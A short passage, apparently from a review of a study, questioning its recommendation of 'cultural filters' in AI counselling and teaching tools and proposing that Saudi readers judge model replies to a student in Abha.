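They also recommend building "cultural filters" into AI systems so that counselling and teaching tools don't give advice that conflicts with users' religious or family duties. The worry is reasonable, but the scores are weak evidence for it. A secular doctor can give a fasting patient good advice about Ramadan if she knows what the fast requires and takes it seriously. Researchers could test whether a model does the same by having Saudi readers judge its replies when a student in Abha asks about his parents, prayers or exams.
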